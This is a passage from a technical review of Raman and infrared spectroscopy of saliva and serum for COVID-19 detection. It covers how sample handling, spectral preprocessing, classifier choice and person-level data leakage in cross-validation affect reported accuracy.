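Dilution is a plausible cause of the gap between this study and earlier ones. As with untreated saliva, the drops probably held too little virus to detect directly, so dilution would have mattered mainly by weakening the host signal. Part of the gap may be unrelated to handling, since the Finnish team's AUC was 0.75 to 0.78 when they had fewer than 200 samples and fell as the dataset grew. To test the effect of dilution fairly, researchers would need to take two swabs from each patient and measure one directly and the other after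 placing it in medium.

### Centrifuging, freezing and thawing

The Montreal team moved the saliva to the laboratory on ice and spun about 1 millilitre of each sample at 4,000 revolutions per minute for 30 minutes at 4 °C. Cells, mucus and food sank into a pellet. The team kept the clear liquid above it, the supernatant, divided it among five small tubes and froze them at −80 °C. On the day of measurement, they thawed a tube at room temperature for 30 minutes and shook it for 40 seconds.

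Centrifuging makes samples more uniform but also removes material. Ember and colleagues expected people with runny noses and coughs to have more mucus in their saliva, yet a model could barely distinguish them from everyone else (AUC 0.57). They suggest that most of the mucus had gone into the pellet. If so, centrifuging removed a possible confounder, but it may also have removed infected cells that would have helped the test.

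The best measurements of how such steps affect a spectrum come from blood. In *Preanalytical Workflow Establishment for Reproducible Clinical Blood-Based Infrared Molecular Fingerprinting*, Dietmann, Guo and colleagues (2026) took repeated samples from 18 healthy people, changed one handling step at a time, and recorded more than 600 infrared measurements. They then trained models to tell the differently handled samples apart. An AUC near 0.5 is the desired result here, because it means the change left no recognisable trace. The table gives their results for plasma (the liquid part of unclotted blood) collected in tubes containing the anticoagulant EDTA.

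| What differed between the samples | AUC for telling them apart |
|---|---|
| Tube half full instead of full | 0.96 |
| Tubes from different manufacturers | 0.81 and 0.97 |
| 1 hour before centrifuging instead of half an hour | 0.52 |
| 2 or 6 hours before centrifuging instead of half an hour | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Centrifuge speed and duration | just above 0.5 |
| 2 freeze–thaw cycles instead of 1 | 0.54 |
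| 3 to 6 freeze–thaw cycles instead of 1 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| 7 or 8 freeze–thaw cycles instead of 1 | 0.89 to 0.92 |

A half-full EDTA tube has twice the intended concentration of EDTA, which absorbs infrared light near 1400 and 1600 cm⁻¹. EDTA also interferes with SERS by sticking to the metal and producing its own signal, according to *Gold- or Silver-Nanoparticle SERS Platforms for Plasma-Based Diagnostics and AI-Driven Analysis* (2026). Delay before centrifuging changes the plasma because blood cells keep consuming and releasing molecules until the centrifuge separates them from it.

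Storage temperature also affected the spectra. Dietmann and colleagues kept portions of one pooled serum at different temperatures for up to eight weeks. The spectra of samples stored at −20 °C differed more from those of the −80 °C samples as time passed, and at 4 °C or room temperature the spectra had clearly changed within a week. The model could also distinguish serum measured 30 to 60 minutes after thawing from serum measured in the first half hour, though this was an easy test because every portion came from the same pool.

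Most of these changes were smaller than the ordinary differences between people, and only the half-full tubes came close. This is reassuring if every sample in a study gets the same mixture of small mishaps, but much less so if the mishaps differ between groups. A handling difference between groups remains however many people take part, whereas differences between people average out as the study grows. Distinguishing healthy people's plasma after three freeze–thaw cycles from their plasma after one gave a higher AUC than detecting COVID-19 in the Finnish swabs. The exact numbers shouldn't be compared too closely, because the fluids and instruments were different and only five people supplied the freeze–thaw samples, but they show that a model could reach an AUC that high without detecting any disease.

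The evidence for saliva is more limited. In *Obtaining a Reliable Diagnostic Biomarker for Diabetes Mellitus*, glucose in saliva stayed stable for 35 days at −20 °C and through two freeze–thaw cycles, but its level fell with further cycles. Other molecules may behave differently. *A Practical Roadmap for Clinical Translation of Metabolic Biomarkers* (2026) notes that freezing and thawing damage some classes of molecule more than others, which produces a consistent bias that can be mistaken for a biological difference.

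Repeat measurements of a stored sample don't reveal any of this. In the Australian infrared study of saliva described earlier, *Pathophysiological Response to SARS-CoV-2 Infection Detected by Infrared Spectroscopy*, the average distance between repeat spectra of one person's sample was 0.19, compared with 0.61 between spectra from different people. The measurement was therefore fairly repeatable, but the repeats shared the same saliva, tube and freezer, so they couldn't show how much those contributed to the variation.

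### Inactivating the virus

Laboratories often kill the virus before measurement to protect staff. The Montreal team instead worked in biosafety cabinets and described no inactivation step.

Gentle heating may not fully inactivate the virus. In *Heat Inactivation of Different Types of SARS-CoV-2 Samples*, Pastorino, Touret and colleagues (2020) found that samples with very high viral loads remained slightly infectious after 30 minutes at 56 °C or an hour at 60 °C. They also tested 15 minutes at 92 °C, which damages proteins far more.

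In *Effect of thermal and chemical treatments used for SARS-COV-2 inactivation* (2022), Lamy, Rubio and colleagues measured how such treatments damage saliva from healthy volunteers. They divided each sample into six portions, left one untreated, and treated each of the other five differently. They then measured 25 substances or enzyme activities in samples from ten people.

| Treatment | Measurements that changed, out of 25 |
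|---|---|
| 65 °C for 30 minutes | 7 |
| 92 °C for 15 minutes | 10 |
| SDS (a detergent) | 13 |
| NP-40 (a detergent) | 5 |
| Triton X-100 (a detergent) | 7 |

Heating at 92 °C also altered five of the 12 protein bands separated on a gel, in samples from eight other people. These were chemical assays, so the counts can't be converted into changes in a spectrum. For example, the activity of the enzyme amylase fell by about 98% at 65 °C, although the amount of amylase protein on the gel hardly changed. Infrared and Raman spectra would respond to altered protein folding, but might show a much smaller change than the enzyme assay did. The detergents raised the measured level of the hormone cortisol roughly tenfold, probably by interfering with the assay. Their strong carbon–hydrogen bands would be directly visible in a spectrum.

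Inactivation is a bigger problem for tests that try to detect the virus itself. *Surface-Enhanced Raman Spectroscopy for Viral Diagnostics* (2026) describes work by Andreeva and colleagues in which inactivated influenza particles gave consistently different SERS spectra from intact ones. A reference spectrum of killed virus may therefore be a poor guide to live virus in a patient's sample. According to the review, mild heat and low doses of ultraviolet light are the least harmful options, but developers still have to balance safety against preserving the signal.

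### The drying drop

In the final preparation step, the Montreal team placed 10 microlitres of supernatant on an aluminium slide and let it dry at room temperature for at least 45 minutes. Their microscope had detected only fluorescence in liquid saliva, but the Raman peaks became visible after drying.

The dried drop was not uniform. The rim of a drop sticks to the slide, and water evaporates fastest there. Liquid flows outwards from the middle to replace it, carrying proteins that pile up at the rim, just as spilled coffee leaves a dark ring. Salts stay dissolved for longer, spread back through the remaining liquid, and crystallise in the centre when the last of the water evaporates.

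The position of the laser therefore affects the result. At the edge, Ember and colleagues found mostly protein bands, at 1003, 1449 and 1665 cm⁻¹. Among the crystals in the centre, they found a strong nitrate band at 1045 cm⁻¹. The 1003 cm⁻¹ band was also strong there, but the other protein bands were weaker, so part of the 1003 cm⁻¹ signal probably came from urea rather than phenylalanine. To check these assignments, they dried artificial saliva containing salts, albumin, mucin and other ingredients, which formed a similar pattern.

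Salt levels vary so much between healthy people that the team removed all spectral data below 1100 cm⁻¹ before training their models. The laser spot covered 24 square micrometres of a drop measuring about 12 square millimetres, so thirty spots, ten in each of three regions, covered about 0.006% of the drop. Measuring the edge took 17 minutes, and measuring the crystals took an hour.

Methods for drying saliva vary between laboratories. Campanella and colleagues found drying times from 3 minutes to 24 hours in published work, and in their own tests, drops on aluminium foil gave less reproducible infrared spectra than drops on polypropylene. More recent studies also differ. In *Development of a Raman-Based Method* (2025), volunteers chewed a cotton swab, and the researchers dried 3 microlitres of saliva for 10 to 15 minutes and measured the ring that formed. In *AI-driven infrared spectroscopy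 in salivary oral leukoplakia* (2026), volunteers spat into a tube, and 1 microlitre dried on the crystal for 2 to 7 minutes. Room humidity also affects drying, so the same protocol may give different films in winter and summer.

The Montreal group later stopped drying the sample. *Liquid saliva-based Raman spectroscopy device* (Ember, Ksantini and colleagues, 2024) describes an instrument that measures a 10-microlitre drop while it is still wet, using a much more powerful laser and a spot of about 1 square millimetre. Going from supernatant to spectrum took 6 minutes, compared with 51 for a dried drop. The average signal-to-noise ratio was almost the same (15.7 wet and 15.3 dry), and it varied less between wet samples.

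The 6 minutes don't include the 30-minute spin or the time needed to thaw frozen samples. About a quarter of the samples (119 of 470) also failed the quality check. In a clinic, each failure would mean a repeat test or no result.

Spectra from liquid and dried saliva aren't interchangeable. Phosphate bands at 877, 989 and 1079 cm⁻¹ were clear in liquid saliva but faint in dried saliva. In liquid saliva, the water band between 1520 and 1720 cm⁻¹ also hid the amide I band, so the team cut their spectra off at 1500 cm⁻¹. A model trained on dried saliva would need retraining to work on liquid samples.

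### When handling differs between the groups

Suppose the infected samples come from a hospital ward and go into the freezer in the evening, while the uninfected samples come from a staff canteen and go into the freezer within an hour. The two groups' spectra will differ even if the virus has no effect on saliva. Testing the model on held-out samples from the same collection won't expose the problem, because the held-out samples differ in the same way.

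Differences in collection and storage may have affected the liquid-saliva study. Ember and colleagues collected samples from healthy hospital and research staff in October 2020, from clinic visitors between December 2020 and April 2021, and from COVID-19 inpatients between January and May 2021. Their models separated infected clinic visitors from healthy staff much better than from uninfected visitors to the same clinic. The team reasonably attributes this to the healthy staff having no respiratory symptoms. But the staff samples were also collected elsewhere and earlier, and may have spent longer in the freezer. The comparison within the clinic is less vulnerable to such differences, because both groups went through the same process and nobody collecting the saliva needed to know the PCR result.

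Recent studies of other diseases used some good practices. *Assessing lung cancer progression and survival with infrared spectroscopy of blood serum* (2025) froze and thawed every sample exactly twice and measured them all in random order. *Towards a Novel Diagnostic Tool for Autoimmune Rheumatic Diseases* (2026) used one freeze–thaw cycle, dried every sample for two hours at 19 °C, and measured them without knowing the diagnoses. Dietmann and colleagues also measured a pooled serum after every five samples to detect instrument drift.

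Measuring samples in random order protects against changes that occur during measurement, such as instrument drift or a rise in room temperature, but not against differences that arose earlier, during collection or storage. Developers can look for these earlier differences by training a model on only the uninfected samples to predict where or when staff collected them. If the model succeeds, the spectra contain information about the collection or about the people at each site, and developers need to balance the infected and uninfected groups by place or time of collection.

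### What to fix and what to test

A maker needs a written protocol that staff at any site can follow in the same way. For a saliva test it should fix at least the following:

- what people must avoid beforehand and for how long, how they rinse, how long they wait, and whether they spit or chew
- the make of tube or swab, the volume, and any medium or additive
- the longest time allowed at each temperature before processing
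- the centrifuge force in multiples of gravity (the same revolutions per minute give different forces in different centrifuges), the duration, and which part of the liquid to keep
- whether freezing is allowed, at what temperature, and how many times
- the inactivation method, applied to every sample
- the drop volume, the slide, the drying time, temperature and humidity, and where the laser points
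- the rule for rejecting a bad spectrum, which software should apply without knowing the PCR result.

Stability experiments show whether those limits are safe. Staff divide fresh samples from infected and uninfected people into portions, measure one immediately, and hold the others for set times at set temperatures, including some beyond the proposed limit. They then compare the model's scores for the portions. If the decision threshold is 0.5 and storage lowers scores by 0.1, a person who scored 0.9 would still test positive, but a person who scored 0.55 would now test negative. The experiment therefore needs plenty of samples with scores near the threshold. The maker should also decide in advance how large a change is acceptable, because a small experiment can easily find no statistically significant difference even when the change is harmful.

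In interference experiments, staff similarly add a likely contaminant, such as coffee, toothpaste, mouthwash, cough medicine, blood or lipstick, to portions of infected and uninfected saliva and check whether any results switch between positive and negative. They should start with the highest amount a patient could plausibly have in the mouth and, if results change, reduce it until they no longer do. Volunteers can then use the product themselves and follow the cleaning instructions, which tests the wiping and rinsing as well as the model.

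A test meant for fresh saliva also needs a direct comparison of fresh and frozen portions from the same people. The Montreal models were trained on saliva that had been frozen at −80 °C, but a patient at a clinic would provide fresh saliva.

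## Turning a spectrum into a positive or negative result

The software receives each spectrum as a list of several hundred intensities, one for each wavenumber. It removes artefacts, puts the spectra on a common scale, rejects bad measurements, calculates a score and compares that score with a threshold. Each step relies on an assumption about which parts of the spectrum matter, and a wrong assumption can remove the difference that the test is meant to detect. Ember and colleagues, the Montreal group that measured dried saliva, described their processing in enough detail for it to serve as an example throughout this section.

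### Cleaning the spectrum

Cosmic rays occasionally hit the detector of a Raman instrument and leave a tall spike a few points wide. The Montreal software detected very steep changes in intensity and removed tall peaks only about 2 cm⁻¹ wide. This assumes that no molecule in the sample produces such a narrow band, which is reasonable for proteins because their bands are several times wider. However, Oancea and colleagues warn that the step can delete real peaks, especially in SERS. Repeat measurements help distinguish real peaks from spikes, because a cosmic ray rarely hits the same point twice. A peak that appears in only one of ten repeats is almost certainly an artefact.

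Smoothing then reduces random noise. The Montreal team used a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a cubic curve to 11 neighbouring points (roughly 10 cm⁻¹ in their spectra), replaces the middle point with the curve's value, and moves along by one point. Smoothing relies on noise varying sharply from point to point while real bands change gradually. A wider window removes more noise but flattens narrow bands and can merge a small band into a larger neighbour. Spikes must be removed before smoothing, because the filter would spread them into shapes that resemble real bands.

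The software next subtracted the broad background produced by fluorescence and the aluminium slide. Its "rolling ball" method estimates the background from the path of an imaginary ball rolled along the underside of the spectrum, which is too wide to enter the peaks. Other laboratories fit a smooth polynomial curve instead. Both methods assume that the background changes more slowly along the spectrum than any band does. If the ball is too small or the polynomial too flexible, the estimated background rises into broad bands such as amide I, and subtraction shrinks them. Subtraction also does not remove the random noise that fluorescence adds, so strongly fluorescent samples remain noisier. Oancea and colleagues add that the fluorescence itself may contain biological information, which this step discards.

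The team cropped out the salt-affected region below 1100 cm⁻¹. This also removed the phenylalanine band at 1003 cm⁻¹ and the RNA band at 813 cm⁻¹, so the model couldn't have used either. Finally, the software averaged the 8 to 10 repeats from each spot.

### Putting spectra on a common scale

Two spectra of the same sample can differ in height simply because the laser was stronger or better focused during one measurement. The Montreal team corrected for this with standard normal variate (SNV) normalisation, which rescales each spectrum using its own mean and standard deviation:

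zᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / s, where s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)).

Here xᵢ is the intensity at point i, x̄ is the mean of the spectrum's n points, and zᵢ is the new value. The table applies the formula to three invented spectra of five points each.

| Spectrum | Intensities | Mean | s | After SNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 9, 15, 9, 10 | 10 | 3 | −1.00, −0.33, 1.67, −0.33, 0.00 |
| B: A doubled, plus 5 | 19, 23, 35, 23, 25 | 25 | 6 | −1.00, −0.33, 1.67, −0.33, 0.00 |
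| C: A with a taller peak | 7, 9, 20, 9, 10 | 11 | 5.15 | −0.78, −0.39, 1.75, −0.39, −0.19 |

SNV makes A and B identical, as intended if B differs only because of a stronger laser and a constant background. But B could also come from a sample that contains twice as much of everything, and SNV would remove that difference too. In the mouse experiment described earlier, infection raised the amount of protein in fluid from the mouth. If it did the same in people and every band grew by the same proportion, SNV would remove this sign of infection.

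Spectrum C shows another side effect of SNV. Only the middle peak changed, by a third, yet after SNV it has barely grown and the other four points have moved. With hundreds of points the distortion is usually much smaller, but a very strong band can still shift the rest of the spectrum. This is one reason to crop before normalising. If the Montreal team had normalised first, the nitrate band at 1045 cm⁻¹ would have affected the scale of every point they kept.

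### Rejected spectra and missing results

Most laboratories discard spectra that look too poor to use. Piazza, Spinelli and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Support Vector Machine Approach for Raman Data Classification*, rejected any saliva spectrum in which more than 10% of the values were zero or the detector had repeatedly reached its limit. They didn't report how many spectra this removed. Ember and colleagues discarded noisy or oddly shaped spectra but gave no numerical cut-off.

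A numerical quality score would be more consistent, but it may not predict whether the model will be right. *Validating Spectral Quality Measures as Proxies for Task Performance* (Qin, 2026) distorted spectra from three public datasets in five ways, such as adding noise or a curved background. It compared 13 quality measures with the resulting loss of performance in identifying bacteria, measuring sugars and identifying minerals. No measure was best for all three tasks. For bacteria, one measure predicted the loss better than the usual mean squared error when the classifier had been trained on clean spectra, but worse when it had been trained on spectra with the same distortion. Twelve of the 13 measures also need a clean version of the same spectrum, which a clinic wouldn't have. A maker therefore has to show that its quality score predicts errors by its own locked model.

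Even a good quality check changes who receives a result. Suppose a clinic tests 100 infected and 200 uninfected people, and the software rejects the samples of 20 infected and 10 uninfected people. Among the rest, it correctly identifies 72 of 80 infected people and 171 of 190 uninfected people, so sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. But only 72 of the 100 infected people receive a correct positive result. The software could plausibly reject a larger share of samples from infected people, because they may have a dry mouth, thick mucus or traces of cough medicine in their saliva.

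Something similar may have happened in the Montreal study. Two of the 33 infected people, both women, are missing from the analysis of the crystals in the centre of the drop, apparently because their spectra were too poor. The best model for women used these crystals and had a sensitivity of 84%. If that figure is based on the other 16 infected women, counting the two missing women as undetected lowers it to about 75%.

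Researchers should therefore report failed measurements separately for infected and uninfected people, at the first attempt and after any repeat. They should also fix the rejection rule before seeing the results, because a developer who already knew them could tighten the rule until it excluded most of the misclassified samples. About a quarter of samples failed on the group's later liquid-saliva instrument, so the choice of rule there could matter more than the choice of classifier.

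### From features to a score

Each Montreal spectrum still contained 700 intensities. The software also fitted bell-shaped curves to 24 peaks and recorded the position, height and width of each, adding 72 features. It then reduced these 772 features in two stages. A quick filter kept the most promising, and a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of 200 decision trees) ranked those that passed. This left 10 to 152 features, depending on the settings, and 90 on average.

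The quick filter probably kept the features that differed most between infected and uninfected people. Ember and colleagues say it kept those that varied most across the dataset, but they had already scaled every feature to the same variance, so it must have used another criterion. Filtering by group difference favours features that happened to differ in this small sample. Filtering by variance would instead favour features that respond to food or salt. Either method can discard a band that is useful only in combination with another.

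Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), one of the most common classifiers in spectroscopy, combines features instead of discarding them. It codes infected people as 1 and uninfected people as 0, and works roughly as follows:

1. At each wavenumber, the software calculates how strongly intensity rises or falls with the code, and uses the answer as a weight.
2. It multiplies each person's intensities by these weights and adds them up, which gives one number per person, called a component.
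3. It removes from the spectra whatever the component accounts for, and repeats the procedure on what is left.
4. It predicts the code from the first few components. A prediction of 0.7, for example, becomes the person's score.

Unlike principal component analysis, PLS-DA looks for patterns that vary with infection, which makes it more efficient but also more prone to overfitting. Two small groups will show some chance differences across hundreds of wavenumbers, and each extra component lets the model fit more of them.

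The Montreal team used a linear support vector machine (SVM). It gives every feature a weight w, adds a constant b and calls the sample positive if the total is at least zero:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b; positive if f(x) ≥ 0.

With two features, weights of 1.5 and −1, and b = −0.5, a person whose feature values are 1.2 and 0.4 scores 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 and tests positive. SVM training chooses weights that balance a wide gap between the groups against a penalty for each training sample inside the gap or on the wrong side. A larger penalty makes the boundary follow the training samples more closely, including any mislabelled ones. A linear SVM adds up the evidence from different bands, so it can't represent a rule such as "this band matters only when that one is high" unless someone supplies the combination as a feature.

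To set the threshold, Ember and colleagues converted the SVM's output to a score between 0 and 1 and minimised

√((1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)²).

In the invented example from the first section, the thresholds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give 0.30, 0.14 and 0.25, so this rule selects 0.5. The rule gives missed infections and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit a screening programme.

### Learning from an uneven drop

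An ordinary classifier learns from spectra that each have a label, but a PCR result applies to the whole person. The Montreal team had up to 30 spectra per dried drop, from the edge, the central crystals and the gaps between them. Labelling every spectrum from an infected person "infected" would mislabel spots that contain no trace of the disease. Averaging the spectra would dilute the signal. If infection raised a band by 30% at two spots out of ten, the average would rise by only 6%.

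Multiple-instance learning avoids both problems by treating each person's spectra as a "bag" with a single label. In a version called MILES, the software pools all the training spectra as references. For each reference, it finds each person's most similar spectrum and records the similarity as exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the two spectra and σ² controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. This gives each person one list of similarities, which the linear SVM can classify. A reference receives a large positive weight if infected people tend to have at least one spectrum like it. A variant, MILDM, keeps only the references that best separate the groups.

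This suits a drop in which a few spots may hold most of the information, but it also makes the method vulnerable to contamination. A single spot with a trace of lipstick could match a reference that the model associates with infection.

The team trained separate models for each region of the drop, using 33 infected people and 38 uninfected people chosen to resemble them in sex, age, symptoms, body mass index and medication. The table gives the AUC of the better method in each case.

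| Region of the drop | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| On crystals | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Between crystals | 0.57 | no reliable model | no reliable model |

For men and women combined, the edge model had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 71%, so it correctly identified about 24 of the 33 infected people and 27 of the 38 uninfected people. The best model for men had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 75%. The best model for women had a sensitivity of 84% but a specificity of about 65%.

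Ember and colleagues concluded that taking sex into account improves detection. This has some independent support, because a model could distinguish uninfected men's saliva from uninfected women's with an AUC of 0.80 on the crystals, so mixing the sexes does add variation unrelated to COVID-19. But the improvement is uncertain. With 15 infected and 20 uninfected men, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.08, twice the rise from 0.76. The team also picked the best region for each sex after seeing the results, and those regions differ. On the edge, the best region for the sexes combined, the women's model did worse than the combined one.

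A check with shuffled labels adds to the doubt. The team ran each analysis 96 times with the true labels and 96 times with random ones. The true labels usually gave clearly higher AUCs, but not for men's crystals, where the reported AUC was 0.72. In a group this small, trying many settings can apparently produce a respectable AUC even when the labels are random. The team also chose the settings and threshold using the same people it used to measure accuracy, so all of these figures are somewhat inflated.

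### Simple models and neural networks

A neural network passes a spectrum through several layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer, so it can learn combinations of bands that a linear model can't. It also has many more weights to estimate. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Raman Spectroscopy Across Open-Source Datasets* (Sineesh and Kamsali, 2026) compared five networks designed for Raman spectra with an SVM and a random forest. None of the spectra came from COVID-19 patients. The table shows the share of test spectra that each method classified correctly.

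| Task | Spectra for training and tuning | SVM | Random forest | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minerals and mineral mixtures | about 90,000 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| 30 strains of bacteria and yeast | 63,000 | 78.1% | 58.8% | 85.9% |
| 8 antibiotic treatments for those strains | 63,000 | 94.1% | 72.3% | 97.1% |
| 32 pharmaceutical compounds | about 2,800 | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

The networks had a clear advantage on the large datasets but almost none on the small one. Most of the remaining errors on the compounds arose because the dataset listed one chemical under two names. Counting the two names as one chemical raised every method's accuracy above 99% and the SVM's to 100%. A larger network, with 85 million parameters, was the least accurate of the five on every task.

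The mineral dataset also shows that accuracy can fall when test samples differ from the training samples. On clean slabs of gabbro, a dark volcanic rock, one network classified 97.8% of spectra correctly and the SVM 84.9%. With dust over half the surface, their accuracy fell to 42.3% and 39.8%. On dusty granite, the network was still much more accurate than the SVM (80.8% versus 61.5%). Networks are therefore sometimes more accurate in unfamiliar conditions, but a high score on clean samples didn't guarantee this.

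*RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, partly supports newer methods. It tested 28 models on 77 datasets, including one on COVID-19. The median dataset had 235 spectra. Tabular foundation models, which are networks already trained on many other tables of data, did best overall. This prior training makes them more promising for small medical studies than networks trained from scratch. However, no method was best on every dataset, and partial least squares would have led the ranking for most of the past few decades.

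COVID-19 studies are much smaller than the datasets on which neural networks have done well. Taking 30 spectra from each of 71 people gives over 2,000 spectra, but only 71 independent examples of how people differ. A sensible developer would start with PLS-DA or a linear SVM and switch to a neural network only if it does better on new patients.

Piazza and colleagues tried to improve the SVM itself. They used 2,409 saliva spectra collected in 2020 from 101 people at two Italian hospitals, of whom 30 had COVID-19, 37 had recovered and 34 were healthy controls. An ordinary SVM treats each training spectrum as exact. Their robust version lets each spectrum vary within a small box of possible values and looks for a boundary that works even for the least favourable point in the box. They tested the models on each person in turn after training them on everyone else.

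Robustness made little difference. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.0% for infected against recovered people, and from 81.0% to 82.5% for infected people against healthy controls. The second gain is one person out of 64. In the other two comparisons, accuracy fell slightly. When the researchers averaged each person's spectra into one, the robust version did worse in three of four tasks, and its accuracy for infected people against healthy controls dropped from 81% to 59%. In every two-group comparison, the published sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, as they would from guessing. This contradicts the accuracies, so the sensitivities and specificities were probably miscalculated.

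The method may also address the wrong kind of error. A box around each spectrum represents small, separate disturbances, but a different instrument or longer freezer storage can shift a whole group of spectra in the same direction.

### What explanations of a model can show

Developers often report which features influenced a model most. With a linear SVM that works directly on the spectrum, each feature's contribution to a person's score is its weight times its value. For more complex models, developers can estimate how much the score depends on each part of the spectrum.

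Such explanations are good at exposing mistakes, for example when a saliva model relies on a lipstick pigment, a band from the transport medium or a region that contains only noise. But a model's reliance on protein bands doesn't show that it is detecting COVID-19, because age, sex and other illnesses can alter the same bands.

An explanation also does not identify the molecule. In the Montreal edge model for both sexes, Ember and colleagues linked the feature at 1146 cm⁻¹ to both mucin and carotenoids. The model would give the same score whether the difference came from inflamed airways, which might raise mucin, or from diet, since carotenoids come from food. Infected people could have been eating less, or the two groups could have had different diets to begin with.

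Importance can also shift arbitrarily between neighbouring wavenumbers because their intensities rise and fall together. A model may use 1448 cm⁻¹ in one training run and 1450 cm⁻¹ in the next with equal success. Oancea and colleagues note that the importance ranking also depends on the preprocessing and the type of model.

In the Montreal study, the best models for men and women shared only two features, near 1205 and 1604 cm⁻¹, and Ember and colleagues suggested that COVID-19 may change men's and women's saliva differently. But the two models used different regions of the drop, and with about 35 people in each group, many features would probably have differed anyway. The team could test this by randomly dividing the same people into two mixed-sex groups, training a model on each and counting the shared features. If these models also shared only one or two, the difference between the sexes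 would need no biological explanation.

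## Splitting the data so that accuracy is not inflated

Developers have to measure a model's accuracy on people whose data were not used to train it. Most COVID-19 studies were too small to set aside a large separate group, so they used cross-validation. In the five-fold version, the software divides the data into five parts, or folds, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth. It repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The measured accuracy can still be too high if information about the test data reaches the model during training, a problem known as data leakage.

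### One person, many spectra

The most common leak in spectroscopy arises because each person usually contributes several spectra. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An efficient primary screening of COVID‐19 by serum Raman spectroscopy*, recorded 15 spectra from each of 157 people, or 2,355 in all. Suppose the software deals these spectra out at random among five folds. Each test spectrum has 14 companions from the same tube of serum, and each companion has about a one-in-five chance of landing in the same fold. The chance that all 14 do so, leaving none in the training data, is about

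0.2¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in six billion.

On average, 11 of the 14 other spectra from the same person are in the training data, and they closely resemble the test spectrum. In the Australian infrared study of saliva, for example, repeat spectra of one person's sample differed about a third as much as spectra from different people. A model can therefore match the test spectrum to the same person's training spectra and repeat their label.

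To see how misleading this can be, suppose the developers ignored the PCR results and labelled each of the 157 people "infected" or "uninfected" by tossing a coin. A model could learn nothing about infection from these labels, but one that copied the label of the most similar training spectrum would be scored as correct whenever that spectrum came from the same person, which could be nearly always.

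Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all of a person's spectra in the same fold. The same model would then predict the coin-toss labels correctly about half the time, no better than chance.

### The Chengdu serum data and its re-uses

Yin and colleagues kept each person's spectra together when splitting the data. They took blood from people in Chengdu, China, between February and May 2020 and measured the serum through the wall of a sealed plastic tube, which protected staff but made the spectra noisier.

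| Group | Main dataset | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed COVID-19 | 53 | 10 |
| Suspected COVID-19, but PCR-negative at least twice | 54 | 5 |
| Healthy | 50 | 5 |

Of the 59 suspected cases, 13 turned out to be influenza and 6 were bacterial infections. The cause of the other 40 remained unknown.

The team trained an SVM on a random 70% of the people, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 50 times. The average accuracy was 0.87 for COVID-19 against suspected cases, 0.90 for COVID-19 against healthy people, and 0.68 for suspected cases against healthy people.

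Yin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.88 for the first figure, which is too narrow. The interval appears to describe the variation among the 50 random splits, so more splits would narrow it even with the same patients. With 107 people in the comparison, an accuracy of 0.87 has a margin of error of about 0.06.

In the independent test, the model classified 90% of the 300 spectra correctly. Each person was assigned to the group the model chose for most of their spectra, and all 20 assignments were correct. Five of the 20 people had COVID-19 without symptoms. They were the only such patients in the study, so all the COVID-19 patients in the model's training data had symptoms.

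A perfect score on 20 people is weak evidence, because the true accuracy could be as low as 83%. For the five people without symptoms, the true sensitivity could be as low as 48%, although Yin and colleagues concluded that the model was highly sensitive to asymptomatic infection. The score is also surprisingly good given the main results. If the model had a 68% chance of being right about each of the ten suspected or healthy people, it would get all ten right only about 2% of the time. Voting over 15 spectra improves those odds, but not by much if spectra from the same tube tend to be wrong together.

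The team published the main dataset as *Data and code on serum Raman spectroscopy as an efficient primary screening*, and it became a popular benchmark. Later papers, including *DeepRaman*, say it covers 177 people, but that total includes the 20 people in the independent test, who aren't in the public files. The number of spectra also differs from that in the original study. *Explainable AI-Based Feature Selection Approaches for Raman Spectroscopy* reports 159 spectra from infected people, 156 from suspected cases and 150 from healthy people, or about three per person. Three experimenters each scanned every tube five times, so each spectrum may be the average of one experimenter's five scans.

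Having fewer spectra per person hardly reduces the leak. With three spectra per person, a random five-fold split gives 1 − 0.2² = 96% of test spectra at least one other spectrum from the same person in the training data.

The table compares how three groups of researchers split these data.

| Model | How the data were split | COVID-19 against healthy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVM (Yin and colleagues) | By person, 70% to 30%, 50 times | 90% |
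| Ensemble of eight models plus a neural network (2021) | By spectrum, ten folds | 98% |
| RamanNet, a neural network (Ibtehaz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2022), in *RamanNet*) | 70% to 30%, 50 times; by person or by spectrum not stated | 95% |

The 98% comes from 250 spectra, which the ensemble's developers called samples. These spectra came from at most 103 people and remained after the developers discarded outliers from an initial 309. The developers balanced the folds by infection status but described no step to keep each person's spectra in the same fold. For more than 90% of the test spectra, the training data therefore probably included another spectrum from the same person. Ordinary logistic regression reached 97% with the same folds, so the ensemble's complexity doesn't explain its high score.

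RamanNet is harder to judge. Ibtehaz and colleagues say they followed Yin's procedure, but they describe it as a random division of the whole dataset and don't mention keeping each person's spectra together. Their network was more accurate than the SVM in all three comparisons, with the largest gain in distinguishing suspected cases from healthy people (82%, compared with 69% for the SVM). This is a real improvement if they split the data by person, but if they split it by spectrum, the network may only be better at recognising individuals. Other researchers could check this by rerunning the published code with each person's spectra kept together.

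### Classifying spectra and classifying patients

*COVID-19 salivary Raman fingerprint* reports results from both kinds of split. The Milan team studied saliva from 30 current patients, 38 recovered people and 33 healthy people, and kept at least 20 spectra from each person. They first tested a simple linear model on each spectrum after training it on all the others, so the training data always included at least 19 spectra from the same person. The model was 97.8% accurate at distinguishing current patients from healthy people and 87.6% accurate at separating all three groups.

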